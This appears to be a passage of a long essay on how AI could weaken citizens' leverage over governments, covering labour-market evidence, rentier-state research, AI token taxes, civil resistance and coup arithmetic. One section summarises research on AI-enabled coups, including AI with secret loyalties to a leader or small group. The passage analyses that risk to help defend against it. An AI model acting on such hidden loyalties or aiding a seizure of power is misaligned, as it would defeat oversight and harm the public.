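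Another objection comes from comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because she can't operate while she is typing. AI has opportunity costs too, since a chip that writes advertisements can't design medicines at the same time. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by Benzell and Fradkin, discusses whether this would give AI a reason to keep trading with people, as humans might trade with ants if ants had something to offer.

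Restrepo accepts that opportunity costs keep wages above zero, but denies that they would leave essential work to people. If AI did half of the bottleneck work and people did the other half, the AI half would expand as the supply of chips grew, but the human half would limit economic growth. At some point it would be worth using chips for the human half too. Likewise, when a small economy trades with a very large one, both sides won't necessarily specialise.

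Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a decent wage either. Restrepo's argument about the AI-free zone works only if labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If people also need land or energy, they may have to outbid AI businesses for them. Korinek and Suh find that fixed inputs such as minerals could stop growth and bring wages down. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, the total of wages and rents would still rise, though this would benefit landlords more than tenants.

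Slow adoption could delay all of this, but the economy might still stop needing workers in the end. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67% of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Only 31% of the users said it had already made them more productive, but firms expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

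### Jobs and hiring in 2026

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations by how many of their tasks language models could do. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It still rose by about 4% in the fifth of occupations where language models could do the most tasks.

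Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and they didn't cut base pay.

The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to assist their own work. This is roughly what economists would expect if AI already replaces workers in some jobs and complements them in others, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in their payroll data than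 in national surveys.

French data show a similar pattern in hiring. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. The French treasury thinks it is too early to determine AI's total effect on jobs (DG Trésor, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, 2026).

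Canada is a useful check because young people there have also struggled to find work. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not occupations were exposed to AI. A newer study by the agency, reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found little evidence that AI caused the decline. The Bank of Canada did find that unemployed people had more trouble getting jobs in highly exposed occupations, but people already working in those occupations were no more likely than other workers to lose or leave their jobs. The Bank's comparison starts in 2019, so AI may explain only part of the change.

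None of these studies finds that employers can do without workers in general. At most, employers may need fewer beginners. Firms that hire fewer beginners still depend on their experienced staff, and may depend on them more in ten years if nobody has trained their replacements. Those workers would have more leverage, unless AI can do their jobs by then.

### How long AI can work alone

Employment figures lag behind what AI can do, since employers take time to adopt it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability more directly with time horizons. If a model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours. On METR's original software tasks, the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR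 has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are still growing fast and getting harder to measure.

The trend seems more reliable than the exact numbers. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal multiples don't represent equal progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

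A model that succeeds half the time can't replace an employee unless somebody can easily tell which half of its work is right. Even at 80% success, a model would complete five tasks in a row only about a third of the time, if its failures are independent and nobody corrects them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's measure with data from AI companies' own work. At 80% success, the projected horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. He attributes the gap to real work being messier than tests.

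AI also does worse where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People who can judge such work keep some leverage for now. METR's tasks provide very little evidence about nursing or repairing power lines, which an economy needs at least as much as software.

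To judge how much the economy depends on labour as a whole, economists need to know what would happen if people stopped working. Time horizons, which measure what AI can do, and payrolls, which count who has a job, don't show this. On 24 October 1975, about 90% of Iceland's women refused to do paid work or housework for a day, and schools and many workplaces had to close. In Restrepo's model, such a strike might hardly matter even if everyone had a job. In Korinek and Suh's, people could still be indispensable even though low wages suggested otherwise. Economists could learn more by studying how firms that use a lot of AI cope when their staff are absent. They could also watch the labour share, which can fall a long way while wages are still rising and nobody has lost a job.

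## Governments that no longer live on their citizens' taxes

A falling labour share would also reduce government revenue, much of which comes from taxes on people's pay. Governments would have to get more of their money elsewhere, most obviously from the companies that profit from AI. According to the dependence argument, a government that doesn't need taxes from its citizens has less reason to listen to them or to pay for their schools. Several governments already get most of their money from oil, and political scientists have studied such governments for more than fifty years.

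### From oil to AI

A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, not on taxes on its people's work. "Rent" here means income beyond what it takes to keep production going. If a barrel costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the rent is $60. Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its current meaning in a 1970 study of Iran. Hazem Beblawi later narrowed it to states whose rent comes from abroad and goes straight to the government, and where only a few people help produce it while the rest distribute or spend it.

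Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, sorted the explanations of how oil might harm democracy into three:

1. In the rentier effect, the government buys off pressure for change. It taxes people lightly, so they are less likely to demand a say, and it hands out jobs and favours. It may also use its money to prevent independent groups from forming.
2. In the repression effect, it spends more on soldiers and police.
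3. In the modernisation effect, the country gets richer without the social changes that usually come with growth. Oil production employs few people, so fewer of them get the education and specialised jobs that would help them organise and bargain.

In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied this reasoning to AI. They called the result the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, which is the tendency of resource-rich countries to do worse than others. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine argue that governments look after people largely because they need them, but they describe the spending as an investment. A government that builds schools gets some of the money back in taxes on the students' later work. If AI did that work, the return would disappear. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to pay for them.

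Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse, because oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army. They also suggest checking government budgets for signs that the curse has begun. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A rich country whose budget starts to resemble Norway's or Saudi Arabia's would have cause for concern.

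### Whether oil keeps dictators in power

Ross tested the claim about oil with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and asked whether its fuel exports, as a share of the economy, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for income, earlier democracy score, the size of the Muslim population and OECD membership. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the dependence argument, because farming employs many more people, but the difference may also arise because the money from crops tends to go to private sellers rather than the state.

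Ross's evidence about taxes is weaker. When he added a measure of the government's reliance on personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil on democracy shrank by only 17%. The influence of taxes on democracy also disappeared within two or three years. He quotes John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but not demands for democracy. If light taxation explains only a modest part of oil's effect, citizens' loss of leverage as taxpayers may matter less than Drago and Laine suppose.

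It is hard to isolate oil's effect by comparing countries, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many other ways. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore examined how each country changed over time, with some data going back to 1800. They found no resource curse. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only eight of 53 countries that relied on resources, and it tended to rise in nineteen. Ross had already reported in his footnotes that oil's effect stopped being statistically significant when he used a similar method.

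Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using Haber and Menaldo's data. Oil states had become somewhat more democratic since the 1970s, but other countries had democratized further and faster, which is easy to miss by looking only at oil states. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without significant oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it.

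Andersen and Ross think the difference was who got the money. Until the late 1960s, a few foreign companies kept most of the rent from oil produced outside the West. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. They admit they can't prove that this caused the change. The average effect is also fairly small. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by between 1 and 5 points out of 100 over five years, depending on whether Andersen and Ross dated the break to 1980 or 1984.

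Even so, Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and concluded there is now good evidence that oil helps dictatorships last. There is much less evidence that it destroys democracies. Andersen and Ross cite studies that found no average effect on countries that were already democratic. If AI income worked like oil income, it would be a clearer danger to people in China, which has no competitive national elections, than to Americans.

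Latin America is an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. He argues that oil can pay for public services without higher taxes on the rich, who then have less to fear from voters. AI might not reassure the rich in this way, because they would own what voters wanted to tax.

### Norway and the Gulf states

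Norway found oil in 1969, when it already had a long-established democracy, a competent civil service and a critical press. It saved much of the money in a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant. Norway is the usual evidence that good institutions can avoid the resource curse. But most Norwegian adults work and pay tax on their wages, so its example doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if the state no longer needed its citizens' work.

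Some of the resource curse also has little to do with rulers' motives. *Natural Resources* (Ploeg, 2011) discusses "Dutch disease", in which resource exports push up the exchange rate and make a country's other industries less competitive. Norway would have faced this problem however much its politicians cared about voters.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently dictators can behave with similar incomes. Between 1995 and 2014, both had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it was still 109 in 2010. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, argue that rulers share oil money when they fear revolt. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) wrongly states that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in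 abject poverty.

A government with a small population can more easily afford to be generous to each citizen. According to Ross's figures from the 1990s, fuel exports were equal to about 46% of the economy in Kuwait and 45% in Nigeria, but Nigeria had to share the money among far more people. But Ross found that small populations didn't account for the link between oil and dictatorship, so Kuwaitis' comfort isn't evidence that they have much say in how they are governed. AI might make a large country rich enough to be as generous to its citizens as Kuwait is.

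The Gulf states also fit poorly with the simplest version of the dependence argument. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work in private companies. They can't vote, and the government can deport them. Citizens get secure public jobs and generous benefits, although the economy depends much less on their work. The rulers need citizens' acquiescence and may feel loyal to them, but they give worse treatment to the people whose labour they need. Workers who are easy to replace have little leverage, as Mohseni's model predicts, and citizenship can protect people whose work matters less.

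### How AI income differs from oil income

Unlike an oil field, an AI company's profits can move abroad if the company transfers ownership of its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Data centres are harder to move, but a company can build the next one elsewhere. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would therefore still depend on somebody. It would have to keep the companies happy, and they could use its need for money to bargain over regulation.

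Competition may also leave AI developers with less rent to tax. Oil exporters formed a cartel, OPEC, which helped them raise their share of the profits. AI developers undercut one another, have to keep paying for new models, and face open-weight competitors that catch up within months. If that continues, much of the benefit will go to the businesses that use AI, or to whoever owns scarce chips, land and electricity. The government would then tax companies of every kind, as it does now, and no single developer could force concessions from it. This wouldn't help workers much if those companies had replaced their staff.

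A bigger difference is who the customers are. Foreign drivers pay for Saudi oil whether or not Saudis have jobs, but AI companies sell a great deal to businesses whose customers live on wages. If wages collapsed, many of those businesses would lose their sales. Drago and Laine reply that companies and governments could go on buying energy, robots and computing power from one another. That might work, but it would require far more complete automation than an oil state has ever needed. Most countries have no leading AI company, so they could lose their wage taxes without gaining any rent.

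### A federal budget with half the labour share

Individual income taxes and payroll taxes provide about 84% of US federal revenue, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. Transformer counts all of this as tax on workers, although some of the income tax falls on dividends, business profits and gains from selling shares. Of every $100 in revenue in the 2025 budget year, about $51 came from individual income tax and $33 from payroll taxes. If two-thirds of the income tax fell on pay, $67 would have come from pay and $26 from capital, including $9 of corporate tax. The other $7 came from customs duties and other sources.

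The labour share was 57% in 2023, by the measure used in ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026). Suppose it fell by half, to 28.5%, so that capital's share rose from 43% to 71.5%. If the size of the economy and the tax rates stayed the same:

Taxes on pay: $67 × 28.5 ÷ 57 = $33.50

Taxes on capital: $26 × 71.5 ÷ 43 = $43.23

Other taxes: $7.00

Total: $83.73

The government would lose about 16% of its revenue, and the economy would have to grow by about 19% to make up for it. Taxes on pay would provide 40% of revenue instead of 67%, and taxes on capital would provide just over half. The real loss could be larger, because shareholders can put off paying tax on their gains by not selling. Unemployed people would also need support. In Britain, income tax and national insurance bring in a smaller share of tax revenue, 42%, but the country also relies on a sales tax,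 which most people pay out of their wages.

ITIF, a technology policy think tank, considers the worry overblown because growth would make up for the lost revenue. In its model, revenue ends up below its starting level after ten years only if the labour share falls to about 21%. But the model's growth rate of more than 4% a year includes inflation, which also raises the government's costs. With growth of 2% after inflation, a fall to about 39% is enough to leave real revenue below its starting level in the tenth year. The model also leaves out the extra tax that owners would pay on their larger share, which makes it too pessimistic in that respect.

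ITIF may be right that governments won't run out of money, especially if AI speeds up growth. That would be good for pensioners, but it wouldn't settle who the government depended on. Official forecasts are little help with this question. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers four scenarios for the US budget. Even in the most severe, where all the additional income goes to well-off owners of capital, the number of workers is only 6% lower than it would otherwise have been.

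### Taxing tokens

In *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, Michel (2026) notes that taxing AI has become popular with politicians in both American parties, which he regrets because he thinks it would hurt the workers it is supposed to help. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists options from water fees for data centres to public ownership, and argues that taxes can check power as well as raise money.

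One option is a tax on tokens, the units AI companies use to bill customers. Irwin and colleagues proposed it in March 2026 as a surcharge on the customer's bill. With a 10% tax, an AI company that charged a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer used the model. A country without an AI industry could therefore collect the tax, and a company couldn't avoid it by moving its data centres.

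Cloud computing companies would check the token counts. If they couldn't, officials would base the tax on a typical count for that kind of model, an idea that Irwin and colleagues borrow from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model had produced its answers. Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two methods are not yet reliable. A company that ran an open-weight model on its own computers could escape the tax unless governments found a way to monitor its chips. The United States might also retaliate. It threatened tariffs when European countries taxed digital services.

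The proposal would exempt AI that businesses buy for their own use, following advice from Korinek and Lockwood (2026). Economists usually dislike taxes on the tools of production because such taxes discourage investment. But under the exemption, a firm could replace its accountants with AI and owe no token tax. A token tax would also raise little at current spending. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spend $176.8 billion a year on AI. Even a 10% tax on all of that would raise $17.7 billion, about a third of 1% of US federal revenue.

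Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to work as long as people still do most of the consuming. If autonomous AI systems eventually absorbed much of the economy's resources, governments would have to tax the systems themselves. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, in which taking more now leaves less to grow for later.

A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in August 2026 would go further than Irwin and colleagues on business use. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that it would tax large AI companies at 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever raised more. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would pay for jobs such as those in construction and elder care. A care worker would have more leverage than someone living on a benefit, because people would miss her work if she went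 on strike. But the government would also take more from AI companies as fewer citizens had ordinary jobs, so its budget would look more like a rentier state's.

### Whether an AI tax would make dependence worse

If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to protect dictators only after governments took the oil income from foreign companies. Most of the income from AI still goes to companies. A heavy tax on it could give a government what nationalisation gave the oil states, a large income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work. In a dictatorship, this is a serious argument against relying on such a tax.

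The argument is weaker in a democracy, because leaving AI untaxed wouldn't restore citizens' leverage. If wages shrank, people would pay less tax whether or not AI companies paid more. Without an AI tax, the companies would keep the money, and citizens can't vote out a company's board as they can a government. An AI tax would replace much of the lost revenue, but the government would still depend less on its citizens. The tax would make that problem worse mainly if the government used the money to avoid answering to voters.

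Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that a tax is the best way to make the public a "co-owner of AI". But a tax gives money to the government, which may not pass it on. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans a stake in the companies through shares. Shares might be harder to take away than an annual payment, though their owners would still rely on courts to protect their ownership.

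Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaskans were angry, and in 2018 they elected a new governor who had promised to restore the full dividend, but he struggled to get the legislature to fund it.

Some economists have suggested that oil states give their oil revenue to citizens and then tax part of it back, so that the government has to ask for it. A country could do the same with income from AI. This would make public spending more visible, but it wouldn't give citizens the leverage that workers have, because a government that controlled the payments could deduct the tax before anyone received them.

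A broader tax on capital would at least make the government depend on everyone who owns shares or property, rather than on a handful of AI companies. That is a reason to care how many people own such assets. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* argues that taxing capital income more like wages would probably do more for the budget than a narrow tax on AI.

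## Soldiers, police and the public's power to refuse

A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would still need people to enforce its orders. Police officers have to arrest protesters, and soldiers have to be willing to shoot, or at least appear willing to. Rulers therefore depend on obedience, as philosophers noticed long ago, and they were looking for ways to avoid that dependence even earlier.

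### Rule by consent and rule by guards

Around 1550 a French law student, Étienne de La Boétie, asked how one man could dominate a million. His answer, in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, was that a tyrant has only the strength his subjects give him, so they can defeat him without fighting if they stop serving. He argued that they go on serving because five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand profit under the six hundred.

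David Hume argued similarly in 1741 that because the governed always outnumber their governors, rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". But he thought a Roman emperor could rule unarmed subjects by force, as long as he persuaded his own guards to support him. On this view, rulers have only ever needed the consent of the people with weapons.

The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the theory into practical advice. *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) lists 198 methods of withdrawing cooperation, from boycotts to mutiny. Critics such as Brian Martin objected that Sharp treats obedience as a personal choice, even though people who need a wage or fear prison often have little choice.

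Johan Galtung, a Norwegian peace researcher, pointed out that refusing to cooperate achieves little against a government that doesn't want a group's cooperation, such as one that is trying to drive a minority off its land. The minority then needs allies among people the government does depend on, and those allies may have to win over others closer to power. Galtung called this the great chain of nonviolence. If AI-controlled machines replaced the soldiers and police at the end of the chain, there might be nobody left to win over.

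### Votes as protection against revolution

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) presents a formal model of how the fear of revolt affects a rich elite that governs a poor majority. The poor are usually too disorganised to revolt, but occasionally they get the chance. The elite can then raise taxes on itself and share out the money, or give the poor the vote. Sharing the money is cheaper, but the poor know that the elite will stop once the danger has passed, whereas the vote lets them set the taxes themselves.

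Suppose a poor worker earns £100 a year and the highest practical tax on the rich would add £30. A revolution would leave her with £120 a year, because the fighting destroys much of what there is to share. She values each year at 90% of the year before it. If the elite pays only in dangerous years, and a fraction q of years are dangerous, its promise is worth the same to her as a steady income of:

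£130 − 0.9 × (1 − q) × £30

If one year in ten is dangerous, the promise is worth £105.70 to her, which is less than she would get from a revolution, so the elite has to offer the vote, worth £130. If eight years in ten are dangerous, the promise is worth £124.60 and the elite can keep power by paying. A constant threat therefore makes democracy less likely. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state before it got democracy.

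Their historical evidence is mostly from Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who introduced the reform bill of 1831, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The resulting act left 23 million people without a vote. Riots in Hyde Park preceded the next big extension of the vote, in 1867, and Sweden's conservatives conceded reform during the unrest of 1918. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* adds that Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands reformed after watching revolutions elsewhere in 1848.

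Acemoglu and Robinson consider other explanations, including Enlightenment ideals and competition between parties, and accept that each probably contributed. They attribute votes for women mainly to changing values and describe the American evidence as more mixed. Their account of Taiwan and South Korea also differs from that of Kulveit and colleagues, who credit investment in education with helping to make both countries democratic. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that early land reform reduced unrest there and so delayed democracy.

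The model has no army, and Acemoglu and Robinson assume that any revolution the poor attempt will succeed. If machines could put down every revolt, the poor would gain nothing by revolting, and the elite in the model would have no reason to offer them money or votes. People who already have the vote are safer, because the model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson drop that assumption, and an elite that dislikes paying for democracy may stage a coup.

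### When soldiers change sides

Revolutions often fail, and the behaviour of the security forces is one of the main reasons. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that had at least 1,000 participants and a large aim, such as overthrowing a government or ending an occupation. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

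Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolent campaigns do better partly because they attract more people, from more parts of society, which makes soldiers and police less willing to attack them. Defections by security forces made success considerably more likely. Chenoweth has described how Serbian police ignored an order to shoot at a crowd in Belgrade in October 2000, and one officer explained that he knew his children were there.

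The comparison has weaknesses. The data leave out protests that police crush before they reach 1,000 people, and people may take up arms mainly against the governments that are hardest to remove. Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the data also omitted many campaigns, and that movements involving riots and other unarmed violence did about as well as peaceful ones. His argument affects the advice to protesters more than the point about soldiers, because soldiers can refuse to shoot at rioters too.

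Protest has also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Chenoweth's suggested causes included smaller crowds, too much reliance on marches instead of strikes, and governments that had learned how to respond. The decline began before AI could do much of a soldier's work, so governments evidently have other ways to withstand protest.

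A single refusal rarely stops an order if leaders can find someone else to carry it out. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government imprisoned him and sent in other units, which killed at least several hundred people.

### Conscripts, votes and taxes on the rich

Rulers who need mass armies also need soldiers who will fight hard. Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni argued in *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) that an elite facing a dangerous enemy may have to give conscripts the vote, because soldiers won't trust a promise of rewards after the war. Swedish campaigners linked military service to the vote with the slogan "one man, one vote, one rifle". Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901 and passed its law on votes for men a few years later.

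Conscription doesn't guarantee the vote, though. Russia adopted it in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906. A group can also gain the vote without being wanted as soldiers, as women did in New Zealand in 1893.

The evidence on taxes is more systematic. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied two centuries of taxation in twenty countries (*Taxing the Rich*, 2016). Countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased their top tax rates much more than countries that didn't, while extending the vote made little difference by itself. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage attribute this pattern to a demand for fairness, with the rich expected to pay more because the state was conscripting poorer men to fight. But countries with mass armies also spent the most on the war, which may help explain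 the tax increases, and most of the evidence comes from the two world wars.

Armies began to need fewer people long before AI. Scheve and Stasavage, with Massimiliano Onorato, studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They concluded that railways made mass armies practical, because trains could move and feed them, and that precise long-range weapons later made such armies less useful. Americans kept the vote after the United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, which counts against any theory that voting rights depend on military service alone. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Americans still worked and paid taxes.

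### Ten thousand people or a hundred

Simple arithmetic shows why the number of people needed to carry out an order matters. Suppose a president unlawfully orders the arrest of the opposition. The order takes 10,000 people to carry out, each of whom decides independently whether to obey, and it fails if a tenth of them refuse.

| People needed | Chance that each refuses | Chance that the order fails |
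|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8% | Almost none |
| 10,000 | 12% | Almost certain |
| 100, picked at random | 12% | 77% |
| 100, chosen for loyalty | 1% | Less than one in a million |

With 10,000 people, the result depends almost entirely on what soldiers in general think. With 100 people drawn at random from the same group, the president has nearly a one in four chance of succeeding by luck. Choosing the 100 people helps him far more than luck does. Even if 9,000 of the original 10,000 would refuse, he only has to find 100 among the other 1,000, and software that monitors dissent could help him find them.

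People's decisions to obey or refuse depend partly on what others do. A soldier may find the courage to refuse after seeing others do so, but may keep quiet if everybody else obeys. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) describes a coup as a coordination problem in which officers mostly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize broadcasting stations early and announce that they have already won.

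80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take over a country because they persuaded the rest of the army not to intervene, although coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Plotters are constrained less by how many people they need than by how many could stop them. Replacing 10,000 soldiers with machines would remove both a president's need for their help and their ability to resist him.

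### Coups with AI and coups with hired guards

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to advanced AI in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry particularly about military or government AI that is openly loyal to an individual leader, AI with secret loyalties, and a small group having much more capable AI than everyone else. The plotters could be heads of state, officers or the executives of an AI company.

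A country could have full employment and still be vulnerable to an AI-enabled coup if one person controlled enough of its weapons. But its armed forces would have to depend heavily on autonomous systems, and those systems would have to work reliably for whoever controlled them. An army with a thousand drones and 100,000 soldiers still has 100,000 people who might object. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, and they want governments to prevent any one person from controlling military AI alone.

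Critics who see this as an old problem have good precedents. Britain hired about 30,000 German soldiers to fight its rebellious American subjects. Bahrain's Sunni rulers, who govern a mostly Shia population, have recruited many of their police from abroad, and Saudi and Emirati forces came to support the government during the 2011 uprising. In 1999, James Quinlivan used the term "coup-proofing" for the ways Middle Eastern rulers protected themselves from their own armies, such as filling special units with relatives and members of their own sect.

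These rulers all became less dependent on ordinary citizens, but they came to depend on their guards. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold his throne to the highest bidder, who ruled for about nine weeks. Egypt's mamluks, enslaved soldiers whom the sultans had bought partly for their loyalty, seized power in 1250. Foreign troops can go home, and the government that lends them can ask for something in return.

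A ruler with machines might depend instead on the engineers who maintain them and the company that supplies the software. Those people would have leverage as long as he couldn't replace them. Like the guards, they might use it for their own benefit rather than the public's. The situation would be new if the machines could also maintain themselves, or if the ruler were also the supplier.

### New commands and slow treaties

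In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone projects under one headquarters. The officials in charge want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command needs authorisation from Congress, but the officials wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not pass a law.

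Nothing in the plan suggests that the United States intends to use these weapons on its own people or to do without soldiers. The same officials were due to tell the armed services how to set up careers in robotics. The risk of a coup depends on how many people will have to approve an attack and whether they will answer to anyone besides the commander.

International rules may not help much with that. On 21 November the 128 countries in the UN's convention on certain conventional weapons decided to spend two years working on an agreement about autonomous weapons. Most wanted it to be legally binding, while the United States and Russia were reluctant. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some governments objected to the word "negotiate", so the countries agreed to "elaborate" one instead.

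The convention applies to armed conflict, including civil war, but expressly excludes riots and similar disturbances. Unless the drafters extend its scope, a government could follow the new rules in war and still send armed machines against protesters at home.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, insisted that AI companies allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei refused to drop these limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

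His reasons differed in the two cases. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and said the law hadn't caught up with it, since the government can already buy records of Americans' movements without a warrant. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for defence, but said that current AI was too unreliable and that, without proper oversight, such weapons couldn't be trusted to show the judgement that professional soldiers do. Better technology could eventually solve the reliability problem, but it wouldn't by itself provide the oversight.

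The government declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. President Trump and Hegseth ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, as the federal court for northern California recounts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That court called the government's evidence "slim" and set the designation aside in August. A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel decision made under a different law. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely.

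Anthropic argued in its request that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The opposing view also has merit. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank sympathetic to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he thinks armed forces can't plan operations if a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful uses of it. An unelected company with a veto over the army would itself be a case of AI power concentration.

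### Whether a supplier or a model could refuse instead

A supplier's refusal differs from a soldier's in several ways. Soldiers may refuse only unlawful orders, whereas Anthropic refused uses that the Pentagon described as lawful. A soldier can see the crowd in front of him, but a company has to set its limits in advance and may never learn what a secret agency does with its model.

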